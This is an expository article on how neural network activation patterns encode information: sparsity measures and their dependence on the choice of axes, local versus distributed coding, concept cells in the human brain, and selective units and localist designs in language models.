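# What activation patterns in neural networks represent: local, distributed, sparse and heavy-tailed descriptions

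## What an activation state is and how its spread is measured

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. In a language model, the input list represents a piece of text, and the output list gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The arithmetic happens in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually applies a nonlinear function to that sum, and outputs a single number, its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

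An activation state, or activation pattern, is the list of activations of all the units in one layer on one input. It is convenient to treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, gives a reason for looking at whole layers. In a network where information only flows forward, each layer is a bottleneck. Later layers receive information about the input only through that layer's vector, so the vector must hold, in some form, everything about the input that they use. Researchers disagree about the form. Some think a single unit stands for a single thing, while others place the meaning in the pattern across many units, in a small set of active elements, or in a graded range of activations with a few strong ones and a long tail of weak ones.

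### Layers, axes and the transformer

Much of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner computations of networks, write the work of one layer as two additions:

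h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the vector into a space that typically has many more dimensions, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, and W₂ maps the result back to the size of the stream. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. People usually call the coordinates of σ's output the transformer's neurons. Because each layer adds its update to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus all the updates so far.

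Changing the axes used to describe a vector doesn't change the vector itself. A set of axes is called a basis, and the units of a layer supply one of infinitely many. Whether that basis is special depends on the part of the network. Inside the MLP, researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis because the result of applying ReLU depends on which axes are used. For example, ReLU turns the two-unit vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again.

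The residual stream, by contrast, is classed by Barez and colleagues as a space with no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and change the activations without changing the outputs at all. Transformers also rescale the stream along the way, but one can fold most of that into the neighbouring matrices.

### Everything readable, no agreed unit

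As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out, a researcher who has a model's files can read every parameter, record every activation on any prompt, and change either one to see how the output changes. Neuroscientists can't get data this complete from a brain. Yet the data don't explain the model's behavior, and they are of little use for predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

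There is no agreed unit of meaning in a network's activations. The single neuron is the obvious candidate, and some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

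Researchers now use "feature" for whatever the right unit turns out to be. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. They deliberately leave its mathematical form open, so it could be a direction, a curved low-dimensional surface, or something that current methods only approximate. Their example is refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from declining a request, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

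It is sensible to leave the form of a feature open, because defining features as directions would assume an answer to a question that the evidence has not settled. But without a fixed form, nobody can count the features in a layer or tell when a list of them is complete. The underlying notion of a concept is also loose. It means a distinct, reusable unit of information, which people may not have a name for.

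### Spread and meaning

It is easy to confuse how activity is spread over the units with what the pattern, or a unit in it, represents. The spread is whether the activity is concentrated in a few units or shared by most of them, and anyone with the list of activations can compute it. A single list is not enough to determine what the pattern represents, because that depends on how the activations vary from input to input and, on most views, on what the rest of the network does with them.

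"Sparse", "dense" and "heavy-tailed" describe how activation is spread, while "local" and "distributed" describe how it represents things. In a local code, you can tell whether a particular thing is present by reading a single unit. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

Writers in neuroscience often place local, sparse and dense coding on one scale. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015), a study of cells in the human medial temporal lobe, puts sparse coding between the extremes of dense and local coding. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* labels the top value of a sparseness index "local code". If exactly one unit fires for each stimulus, and a different unit each time, the code is local, but the index does not test whether the units differ. If the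 same unit fires alone for both dogs and tax forms, the index still takes its top value, even though that unit's firing does not show which of the two is present.

The number of active units also doesn't determine whether a code is local or distributed. Suppose a panel has eight warning lamps, one for each possible fault in a machine. If all eight faults occur at once, every lamp lights up and the pattern is as dense as possible, but each lamp is still a local signal because it indicates only one fault. A code in which exactly two of eight units are active at a time allows 28 patterns, and each unit is active in seven of them. If each pattern stands for a different thing, this code is both fairly sparse and distributed.

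### The measures

Let r₁, …, r_N be the activations of N units on one input. The simplest measure of spread is the number of units with nonzero activation. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) compare fifteen measures from signal processing and explain that this count works badly on real data because an infinitesimally small value adds as much to it as a large one. A little noise therefore makes every vector look dense. Counting only the values above some threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold.

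A measure from neuroscience, which goes by the names of Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, needs no threshold:

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

If k of the N units fire equally and the rest are silent, a equals k/N. It therefore generalises the share of active units to cases where units are active to different degrees. It ranges from 1/N, when only one unit is active, to 1, when all are equally active, so small values mean sparse. Many papers use a rescaled version by William Vinje and Jack Gallant, S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/N), in which 1 means sparse and 0 means dense. Confusingly, *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, a study of the olfactory bulb, uses the opposite convention, so a cell with a "sparseness" near 1 responds about equally to all odours.

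Machine-learning researchers more often compare two ways of taking a vector's length. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. Their ratio is

χ = L2 / L1 = √(Σr²) / Σ|r|

χ ranges from 1/√N for a uniform vector to 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) applied it to an older kind of language model. For non-negative activations, a = 1/(Nχ²), so the two measures rank patterns with the same N identically by sparsity.

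Kurtosis comes from statistics and has to do with tails. In its reduced form it is

k = mean of (r − r̄)⁴ / [mean of (r − r̄)²]² − 3

where r̄ is the mean activation. The 3 is there so that a normal (Gaussian) distribution scores zero. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, this is the definition of sparseness, and high sparseness simply means that the responses have heavier tails than a Gaussian. So in part of the literature "sparse" and "heavy-tailed" are one property under two names, while elsewhere a sparse pattern is one with many silent units.

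Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, four of which come from the economics of inequality. Sparsity should fall when some activity moves from a strong unit to a weaker one, or when a constant is added to every unit. It should rise when one unit grows without limit, or when silent units are added. It should stay the same when every unit is multiplied by a constant, or when the vector is joined to a copy of itself. Only the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, met all six. The Treves–Rolls measure was not among the fifteen, but it meets them too. This follows easily from a = m²/(m² + v), where m is the mean and v is the variance. The ratio χ fails because it drops by a factor of √2 when the vector is duplicated.

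### Eight units

The table uses four example patterns over eight units to show how much the measures can differ. "Energy" here means the sum of squared activations.

| Pattern | Nonzero units | a | L2/L1 | Reduced kurtosis | Energy in the strongest unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at 1, the rest at 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 3.14 | 100% |
| Two units at 1, the rest at 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | −0.67 | 50% |
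| Halving: 1, 1/2, 1/4, … 1/128 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 75% |
| All eight units at 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.35 | undefined | 12.5% |

The measures rank the halving series differently. By the count, it is as dense as the bottom row, since all eight units are nonzero. By the Treves–Rolls measure, it resembles a pattern with three equally active units (3/8 is 0.375), which makes it somewhat less sparse than the pattern with two. By kurtosis and by the share of energy in the strongest unit, it is clearly sparser than the pattern with two. This is because higher powers give more weight to the largest entry, and the halving series has one entry that stands out, while the two-unit pattern has a tie. The measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because a graded pattern has no definite number of active units and each formula measures something slightly different.

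Weak background activity causes a similar problem. If one unit is at 1 and the other seven are at 0.1 instead of 0, a rises from 0.125 to 0.34, although a threshold of 0.5 would still pick out one unit in eight. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) makes this objection to the Treves–Rolls measure: for neurons that are not strictly on or off, weak off-target firing can dominate the value, which then hardly depends on the strong responses that researchers care about. Threshold measures and the Treves–Rolls measure do not always disagree. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025), both a threshold measure and the Treves–Rolls index showed that sparsity rose as a machine-learning model grew from 2 to 2,048 units. When two measures with different weaknesses agree on a trend, the trend is probably not an artefact of either.

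The list r₁, …, r_N can run over units or over inputs. In the table it runs over units on a single input, which gives population sparseness, a measure of how few units respond to that input. Running it over inputs for a single unit gives lifetime sparseness, a measure of how few inputs that unit responds to. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses the same formula for both.

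The pattern value a and the lifetime value can disagree completely. Suppose one of eight units fires on every input and the other seven never fire. Each pattern is then as sparse as possible, with a at 0.125, while the one working unit is as dense as possible, with a lifetime value of 1. If instead all eight units fire together on one input in eight and are otherwise silent, every unit is highly selective, but the only active pattern is fully dense. Real codes are less extreme, but *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* reports that the two values correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes.

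The distinction matters because an experimenter with one electrode can measure only lifetime sparseness, and neuroscientists long inferred population sparseness from it. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports simultaneous recordings from a large, dense population of neurons in the visual cortex of awake macaques. About 0.5% of the cells reached at least half of their maximal response to a given natural image. Population and lifetime sparseness were comparable in that data set, but the code was considerably sparser than earlier single-cell recordings had suggested. Both quantities are easy to compute for an artificial network, so there is little reason to infer one from the other.

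### Changing the axes

All of these measures work on coordinates, and coordinates depend on the axes. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another. Divide the standard eight-by-eight one by √8 and it becomes a change of axes that keeps every length and angle as it was. Apply it to the pattern with only the first unit active, and the result is eight entries of 1/√8, or about 0.35 each. The value of a goes from 0.125 to 1. (Starting from any other single unit, half of the entries come out negative. One then has to put absolute values into the formula, because the plain mean is zero and a would be zero too.)

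Applying the same matrix again restores the original pattern, so no information is lost. The other rows of the table change too. The pattern with all eight units equal becomes one with a single nonzero entry, so the sparsest and densest patterns swap. The pattern with two equal nonzero units becomes one with four, giving a = 0.5. For the halving series, a rises from 0.37 to 0.75.

A claim that an activation state is sparse must therefore specify a set of axes. After the nonlinear function of an MLP, the neurons are a good choice because the function acts on each one separately. In the residual stream, the architecture gives no such reason to prefer the stored coordinates. A vector that looks dense in those coordinates might be sparse in another set of directions. This possibility motivates sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn such a set from data.

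### Harder inputs, sparser states

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how spread changes with input difficulty in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They prompted the models to answer without written reasoning and took the residual-stream vector h at the last layer and the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its next token. Their main measure, Top-k energy, is the share of the sum of squares held by the largest k percent of the coordinates. They also used the Gini index, the Hoyer measure (a rescaled version of the L1 and L2 comparison) and an effective rank. The effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p) / d, where p₁, …, p_d are the squared coordinates divided by their total. A low effective rank means that a few coordinates hold most of the sum of squares.

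The experiments varied difficulty in four ways: harder mathematics problems, more wrong options in multiple-choice questions (15 or 20 choices instead of 10), passages that contradict what the model learned in training, and longer contexts (8,000 to 64,000 tokens). In all four, the final state became more concentrated as the task got harder. Contradictory passages, for instance, raised Top-5% energy by about 0.06 and lowered effective rank by about 0.03.

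The relation between difficulty and sparsity is much stronger across difficulty grades than across single problems. Across the five grades of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the correlation between grade and sparsity exceeds 0.89 in absolute value for each of the three measures Jin and colleagues plotted. For single problems from the larger DeepMath-103K set, the correlation between difficulty and Top-5% energy is only 0.13 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.27 in the 1.5-billion one, so difficulty accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the first and about 7% in the second. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation is slightly negative, at −0.07. The effect is therefore an average tendency of the last layers, as they stress, and can't be used to tell whether a particular question is hard.

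The largest contrast comes from a test that puts a short context before a simple question about the colour of a fruit. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top 5% of coordinates hold 57% of the energy when the context is a related sentence, 58% when it is an irrelevant sentence, 60% when it is a false sentence, and 76% when it is a random word. However, the random context also differs in form, because it is a single word and the others are sentences. Prompt length may also confound two of the four main tests, because extra options and longer contexts both add text. Length alone cannot explain the results if the shortest context gives the sparsest state, but it is unclear how much of the effect is due to difficulty itself.

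The effective rank column in the same table is hard to make sense of. If 5% of the coordinates hold 57% of the energy, the formula above gives an effective rank of at most about 0.35, but the table lists 0.67. Averaging over samples does not explain the difference, so the column may use a different definition.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a model develops broad, dense states for inputs it has mastered but not for unfamiliar ones. To support this, they trained transformers from scratch on an artificial set of linked facts. In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, Top-5% energy rose from 0.275 to about 0.32 in the first 1,300 steps and fell back to 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed high. Easy and hard items differed only slightly (29.6% against 30.1% at step 2,500), and the smaller models showed no clear trend. Jin and colleagues also offer a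 proof that activity should first contract and later spread. They attribute the contraction to weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small, but the setup they describe for the artificial facts used no weight decay, so the proof cannot account for that experiment.

Older evidence partly conflicts with this. Saphra and Lopez found that frequent input words went with more concentrated activations in their model, a recurrent network with two layers of 200 units. If frequency is a kind of familiarity, then familiarity went with sparsity there. The two results concern different architectures and layers, and both may be right, but then it is not a general rule that familiar inputs have dense activations.

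The choice of axes affects the finding more than any of this. Jin and colleagues measured the residual stream in its stored coordinates. Since the stream has no privileged basis, someone could rotate it at random and adjust the matrices to compensate, and the model would answer every question exactly as before. In the rotated copy, the coordinates of almost any state would look like draws from a normal distribution. The largest 5% of such draws hold about 28% of the energy for easy and hard problems alike, so the trend would almost disappear. In the actual Qwen model the largest 5% hold 57%, about twice as much, which shows that training aligned much of the activity with particular coordinates, although the stream's additive structure did not require it.

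## Local coding: one unit for one thing

The simplest account of an activation pattern is that each unit stands for one thing. Much of the argument over this view comes from the study of brains and predates large language models by decades. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe gave a common definition in 1995. In a local representation, "activity in individual units can be interpreted directly", whereas interpreting a unit in a distributed code requires knowing the state of other units. This definition allows several units to have the same meaning. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) quotes it and bases its case for local coding on it.

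In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that cells high up in the brain's sensory pathways, which he called gnostic neurons, respond to whole objects or categories. Horace Barlow's broader neuron doctrine of 1972 held that what a person perceives at any moment corresponds to the activity of a fairly small number of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* discusses both proposals alongside an older idea from William James, who imagined a single "pontifical" cell in which all of a person's experience comes together.

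The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells" from his brain, then moves on to grandmother cells. For decades afterwards, textbooks used the term mostly for a view that researchers were expected to reject. Even in the joke, thousands of cells represented one mother, so it was never a good objection that the death of a single neuron would erase the brain's representation of a grandmother.

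### Cells that respond to one person

Recordings from people made the view respectable again. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes picked up 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", mixtures of neurons that the researchers could not separate, for a total of 993 units in the medial temporal lobe, a region that matters for memory. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had made a unit respond.

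In the later sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. One unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and barely fired for the rest of the 87 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. A third fired for the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient thought were the same building. These responses matched what the patient recognised, and visual details shared by the pictures can't easily explain them.

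Fifty-one of the 132 units passed a statistical test for this kind of invariance, but eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals or objects. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston unit also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that if half an hour of testing is enough to find a picture that drives a cell, the cell probably responds to other things too, and they did not claim to have found cells that code for only one thing.

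If a patient knows 20,000 people, places and objects, and each cell responds to exactly one of them, a set of 94 pictures would activate about one cell in 200, or roughly five of the 993 units, but 132 responded. The researchers chose pictures that the patients were likely to know, and many units mixed several neurons. Both facts raise the expected number, but they would have to raise it more than 20-fold to explain the result.

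The group published numerical estimates in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). According to Plaut and McClelland's summary in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, each familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the region, or about two million, and each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 things. Discover (2009) reported lower estimates from Quian Quiroga, of about a million neurons for each image and a few dozen images for each neuron.

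Researchers now usually call these neurons concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of these also responded to the matching written name. According to the study, any of the silent units might also have qualified if the set had included the right picture. Both the count and the finding that a unit responds to only one picture therefore depend on which pictures were shown.

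### Does a selective neuron mean one thing?

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that his field had been too quick to dismiss grandmother cells. Some models of word recognition use local codes, with one unit for each word. Their main rivals, parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, learn distributed codes, and many psychologists believed that neuroscience favoured them. Bowers argued that highly selective neurons are compatible with local models but harder to reconcile with dense patterns in which a single unit responds to many unrelated things. He considered such patterns central to the PDP approach.

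Plaut and McClelland, two leading PDP modellers, replied in 2010 that no such claim is part of PDP. In their approach, training determines how many units are active and how similar the things that activate each unit are. They also questioned whether selective firing can be used to tell the two kinds of model apart. Their example was the interactive activation model of reading, which McClelland had built with David Rumelhart in 1981. It has separate layers of units for the strokes of letters, letters, and whole words. When the input is "blur", the unit for "blur" becomes strongly active and the unit for "blue" partly active, because the two words share letters. Most local theories also assume several copies of each unit. Each word in a local model therefore activates many units, and each unit becomes active for many words. The same description fits a distributed model. Someone who could only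 record activity would struggle to say which unit represents the word, or whether any single unit does.

Bowers had already given his answer in his 2009 article, where he distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. The "blue" unit, for example, responds to two words but codes for only one. Plaut and McClelland objected that he never defined "codes for" and suggested that he must mean where the network's knowledge is stored. If the "time" unit is deleted from the reading model, the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word, because only that unit's connections store the fact that it is one. This criterion is clear, and anyone with an artificial network can apply it. But it requires an intervention, so it can't be applied using only the recordings Bowers relied on, which show just which stimuli make a neuron fire.

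The recordings also cover few stimuli. Plaut and McClelland cite a study of monkeys in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. That neuron may have responded to some part of the face that untested faces share. If the other 849 neurons code for untested faces, this one may respond to untested faces too. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 things that drive a concept cell might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the underlying analysis put the share of distinct stimuli that drive a typical neuron at 0.2% or more, so a neuron could respond to just one thing only if there were at most 500 things.

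Their last objection concerns what counts as one thing. Nobody has a neuron for the particular piece of toast they ate this morning, since they had never seen it before. A unit for toast in general would treat white and brown, buttered and dry toast alike, although these differences sometimes matter, and adding a unit for each variety raises the same problem again within that variety. If every past piece of toast has its own unit, many units together recognise the next piece, and the knowledge is no longer local. The objection seems serious for open-ended classes, but it is much weaker for words or for the people someone knows, which form a fairly stable list. Many of the local models in psychology are models of words.

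In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and recordings together. But according to Roy, they, like Plaut and McClelland, required a local cell to respond to only one class of stimulus. They had found a neuron that fired for a spider and a snake but not for other animals.

Roy rejected the demand. Each letter unit in the reading model responds to many words, yet we can still say what it stands for. In his view, a cell is local if it has "meaning and interpretation" by itself, however many things activate it. Local cells are common by this standard. For example, many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle, and the hippocampus has cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

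Roy cites a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues, who found four neurons in each patient that each responded to a different image. The patients then saw two of the images overlaid and tried to make one of them clearer by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the picture according to how the neurons fired. They succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. Roy concludes that a single cell was enough to identify what a patient was thinking of. However, the computer compared the firing rates of different cells, and the answer could only be one of two images. If the Aniston cell also fires for dozens of other people and things, its firing identifies Aniston only when most of the others have been ruled out.

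Roy's standard is also easy to meet after the fact, because one can nearly always find a description that covers two or three cases. A cell that fires for Aniston and Kudrow might stand for *Friends*, and one that fires for a spider and a snake might stand for frightening animals. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and less strongly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Such a description is useful only if it correctly predicts how the cell will respond to things the researchers haven't tested yet.

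### Single units in artificial networks

Researchers can record and alter units much more easily in artificial networks than in brains. In 2017 David Bau and others introduced network dissection, a method for labelling the units of image-recognition networks. For each unit, they found the parts of images where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as lamp or grass. If the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. Many units qualified. When they rotated the axes of a layer at random, which loses no information, the number of distinct detectors fell sharply, so in these networks the units were better axes for finding concepts than random ones.

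In the same year, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found what is now the best-known single unit. They had trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews, and one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with about 92% accuracy, less than one percentage point below a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value while the network generated text also made the text positive or negative, depending on the value. Few units pass both Thorpe's test and the intervention test so well, but neither result rules out that the unit also carries other information.

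Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) searched more systematically for local units in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* They trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort 500-bit strings into ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits that were 1 in every member, and the other bits were random. They counted a hidden unit as local if its activations for one class did not overlap at all with its activations for the other nine. With 50 strings in the class and 450 outside it, the probability of this by chance is about 4 in 10⁷¹.

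This criterion handles the problem of partly active units well. The "blue" unit may respond to "blur" as much as it likes, provided that "blue" always activates it more. Because the data set is small, one can also check every input. By the criterion, usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were local. The share depended on the training set-up:

- The number of local units fell as Gale and colleagues randomly deleted bits from the shared blocks, and it reached zero at a deletion rate of about 40%. Local units appeared only when the members of a class had enough in common.
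- Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step, raised the average number of local units from 18 without dropout to 74 when it switched off 90% of them. At the rates people normally use, between 20% and 50%, the average was 16 to 21, so the effect was small.
- When the output layer had one unit for each class instead of a distributed pattern, far fewer local units appeared in the hidden layer. Gale and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few local units and adds fewer if the output already supplies them.

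They predicted from the last result that local units would be rare in the layer just before the output of a deep classifier and more common in its middle and higher layers. Their data cannot test this prediction because they built a shortcut into every class. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce local units even when it isn't designed to, but they provide little evidence about how common such units are in networks trained on photographs or text.

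Gale and colleagues also mention that a network might need local codes to keep several items active at once. If two words are active together as overlapping patterns, the sum of the patterns may fit other pairs of words equally well. In earlier work from Bowers's group, PDP models learned local codes when they had to keep several items active at once.

### What selectivity measures count

Measures of selectivity differ in which inputs they use. Suppose a network processes 50,000 pictures, 500 of them of dogs. One unit has an activation of 1 for 50 of the dog pictures, 0.5 for 200 other dog pictures and 4,000 non-dog pictures, and 0 for the rest. The table gives this unit's score on five measures.

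| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-50 share | Share of dogs among the 50 pictures that activate the unit most | 100% |
| Mean contrast | Mean activation for dogs minus the mean for the rest, divided by their sum | 0.76 |
| ROC area | Chance that a random dog picture activates the unit more than a random other picture (ties count half) | 0.71 |
| Share of dogs when active | Dogs among all the pictures that activate the unit | 6% |
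| Gap | Lowest activation for a dog minus the highest for anything else | −0.5 |

The unit is inactive for half of the dogs, and 94% of the pictures that activate it show something else. But the 50 pictures that activate it most strongly all show dogs, so someone who looks only at those will probably call it a dog detector. The strongest inputs show what activates a unit most, but the rest of the network also receives its weaker activations, which are far more numerous. The same caution applies to network dissection, because its labels come from the top 0.5% of activations.

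The mean contrast can also be misleading. A unit that fires for only one of the 500 dog pictures, and for nothing else, still gets a perfect score of 1.

Gale and colleagues require a positive gap of at least 0.05. They also wanted to count units that switch off for their class, but their printed formula gives such units a negative score, so they presumably meant the size of the gap in either direction. A single odd picture is enough to make a unit fail this criterion. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the ROC area instead, and the median for their 51 invariant units was 0.94. An area below 1 means that some other picture drove the unit at least as strongly as one of the preferred pictures, so at least half of those units would fail the gap test. The number of local cells therefore depends on the criterion, even when the recordings are the same.

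Recent work on language models tends to find units by contrasting inputs and then test them by intervening. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searched seven open-weight models for the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. These units also responded to new sentences with the same phenomenon, and intervening on them changed how the models handled it. The intervention matters because ranking units by a contrast always produces a top group, even if no unit is especially selective. Different types of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, shared many of their units, including in Russian and Chinese, so these units are specialised for something broader than a single rule of grammar.

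### Building locality in

Since ordinary training produces few clearly local units, some researchers try to design them in. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs*, proposed a "locality dial", a setting that moves a language model between local and distributed representations. The dial penalises attention across the boundaries between blocks of tokens, so it controls which parts of the text the model uses, not how many meanings each unit has. Every neuron could remain polysemantic even if the model had no attention across those boundaries.

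*Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) sets out the mathematics. Attention gives each position in the text a score and turns the scores into shares. Suppose a block contains a position whose score exceeds that of every position outside the block by a margin δ. If N positions lie outside, the share of attention that goes to them is at most

N · exp(−δ/τ)

where τ is a temperature that controls how sharply attention favours high scores. With Diederich's example values for a strongly local model, δ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the exponential is about two in a billion. The bound is correct, but the margin is an assumption about the trained model, and once one grants it, concentrated attention follows almost immediately.

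The main theorem is meant to show that large enough penalties force the attention weights to zero outside a single block. The proof divides the query and key matrices, which compute the attention scores, into parts that belong to different positions in the text. A standard transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so they have no such parts, and it is unclear how the theorem applies to standard transformers. Diederich also proposed, but did not test, letting a model add new blocks or whole specialised models when its attention is too spread out, and letting users insert rules without interrupting training.

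The first experiments came in late 2025, when Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, trained two-layer transformers with about 23 million parameters, using windows of five consecutive tokens as the blocks. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word (lower is better), was 8.51 at the dial's most local setting and 4.66 at the fully distributed one. An intermediate setting of 0.6 reached 4.65, which Diederich presents as combining the advantages of both. But attention at 0.6 was hardly more concentrated than with no penalty, with an entropy of 7.14 bits against 7.18. Diederich also trained a separate model for each setting, so the comparison does not test the claim that one can turn the dial without retraining.

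The numbers look doubtful. All the models predicted more than three quarters of the next words correctly, far more than expected of models this small on Wikipedia text. If the 200 tokens in each entropy sample formed one passage, and each position could attend only to itself and earlier ones, the average entropy could be at most about 6.2 bits. A value of 7.18 bits suggests that the models could attend to the words they had to predict.

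Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-2 Small, on a book of his own. He replaced the fixed windows with blocks of related words and applied most of the penalty in the last layers. In the version that performed best, perplexity rose only from 7.57 to 7.87, but adherence to the blocks was low. It was 0.194, compared with 0.119 without any penalty and 0.509 with an equally strong penalty in all layers, which raised perplexity to 9.27. In the one sentence that Diederich analyses layer by layer, adherence was 0.62 in the first layer, which had no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, where the penalty was strongest. A version with more of the penalty in the middle layers offered a better trade-off, with an adherence of 0.363 at a perplexity of 7.96.

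Concept bottleneck models, which route predictions through a layer of concepts people can understand, are closer to Thorpe's definition. Most have been small, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts. The designers fix the concepts in advance, so nobody has to guess what an element stands for from its strongest inputs. But an element trained to match a concept may still carry other information, so one would still have to check how it responds to inputs unrelated to its label.

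## Distributed coding: meaning in the whole pattern

In a distributed code, most units respond to several unrelated things, which would be a nuisance in a local code, and the meaning lies in the pattern the units form together. The usual definition, that many units represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things, comes from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986), a chapter of the book that launched the PDP approach. They applied it only within groups of units, so things as different as mental images and sentence structures would still have separate groups.

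A distributed network stores only connection strengths, not the patterns themselves, and each connection helps to recreate many patterns. If part of a pattern becomes active, those units turn others on or off through the connections until the pattern is complete. This allows recall from a partial or slightly wrong description, such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician". Remembering something and reconstructing it plausibly both end in a stable pattern, so there is no sharp line between them.

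### Similar things, similar patterns

The main argument for distributed coding is that it helps a network generalise. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a local code, the new fact changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit, so the network needs an extra mechanism to generalise, such as activation that spreads between related units. In a distributed code, the fact carries over to gorillas automatically if the two animals have similar patterns.

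Suppose the pattern for each ape has six active units, four that all apes share and two of its own. An output unit for "likes onions" adds up the weights from the active units, and all weights start at zero. Training divides each correction equally among the weights from the active units. Teaching the network that chimpanzees like onions (a target of 1) raises six weights by 1/6 each. The gorilla pattern includes four of those six units, so the output for gorillas is now 4/6, or about 0.67, without any training on gorillas. The output for a tractor, whose pattern shares no units with the ape patterns, is still 0.

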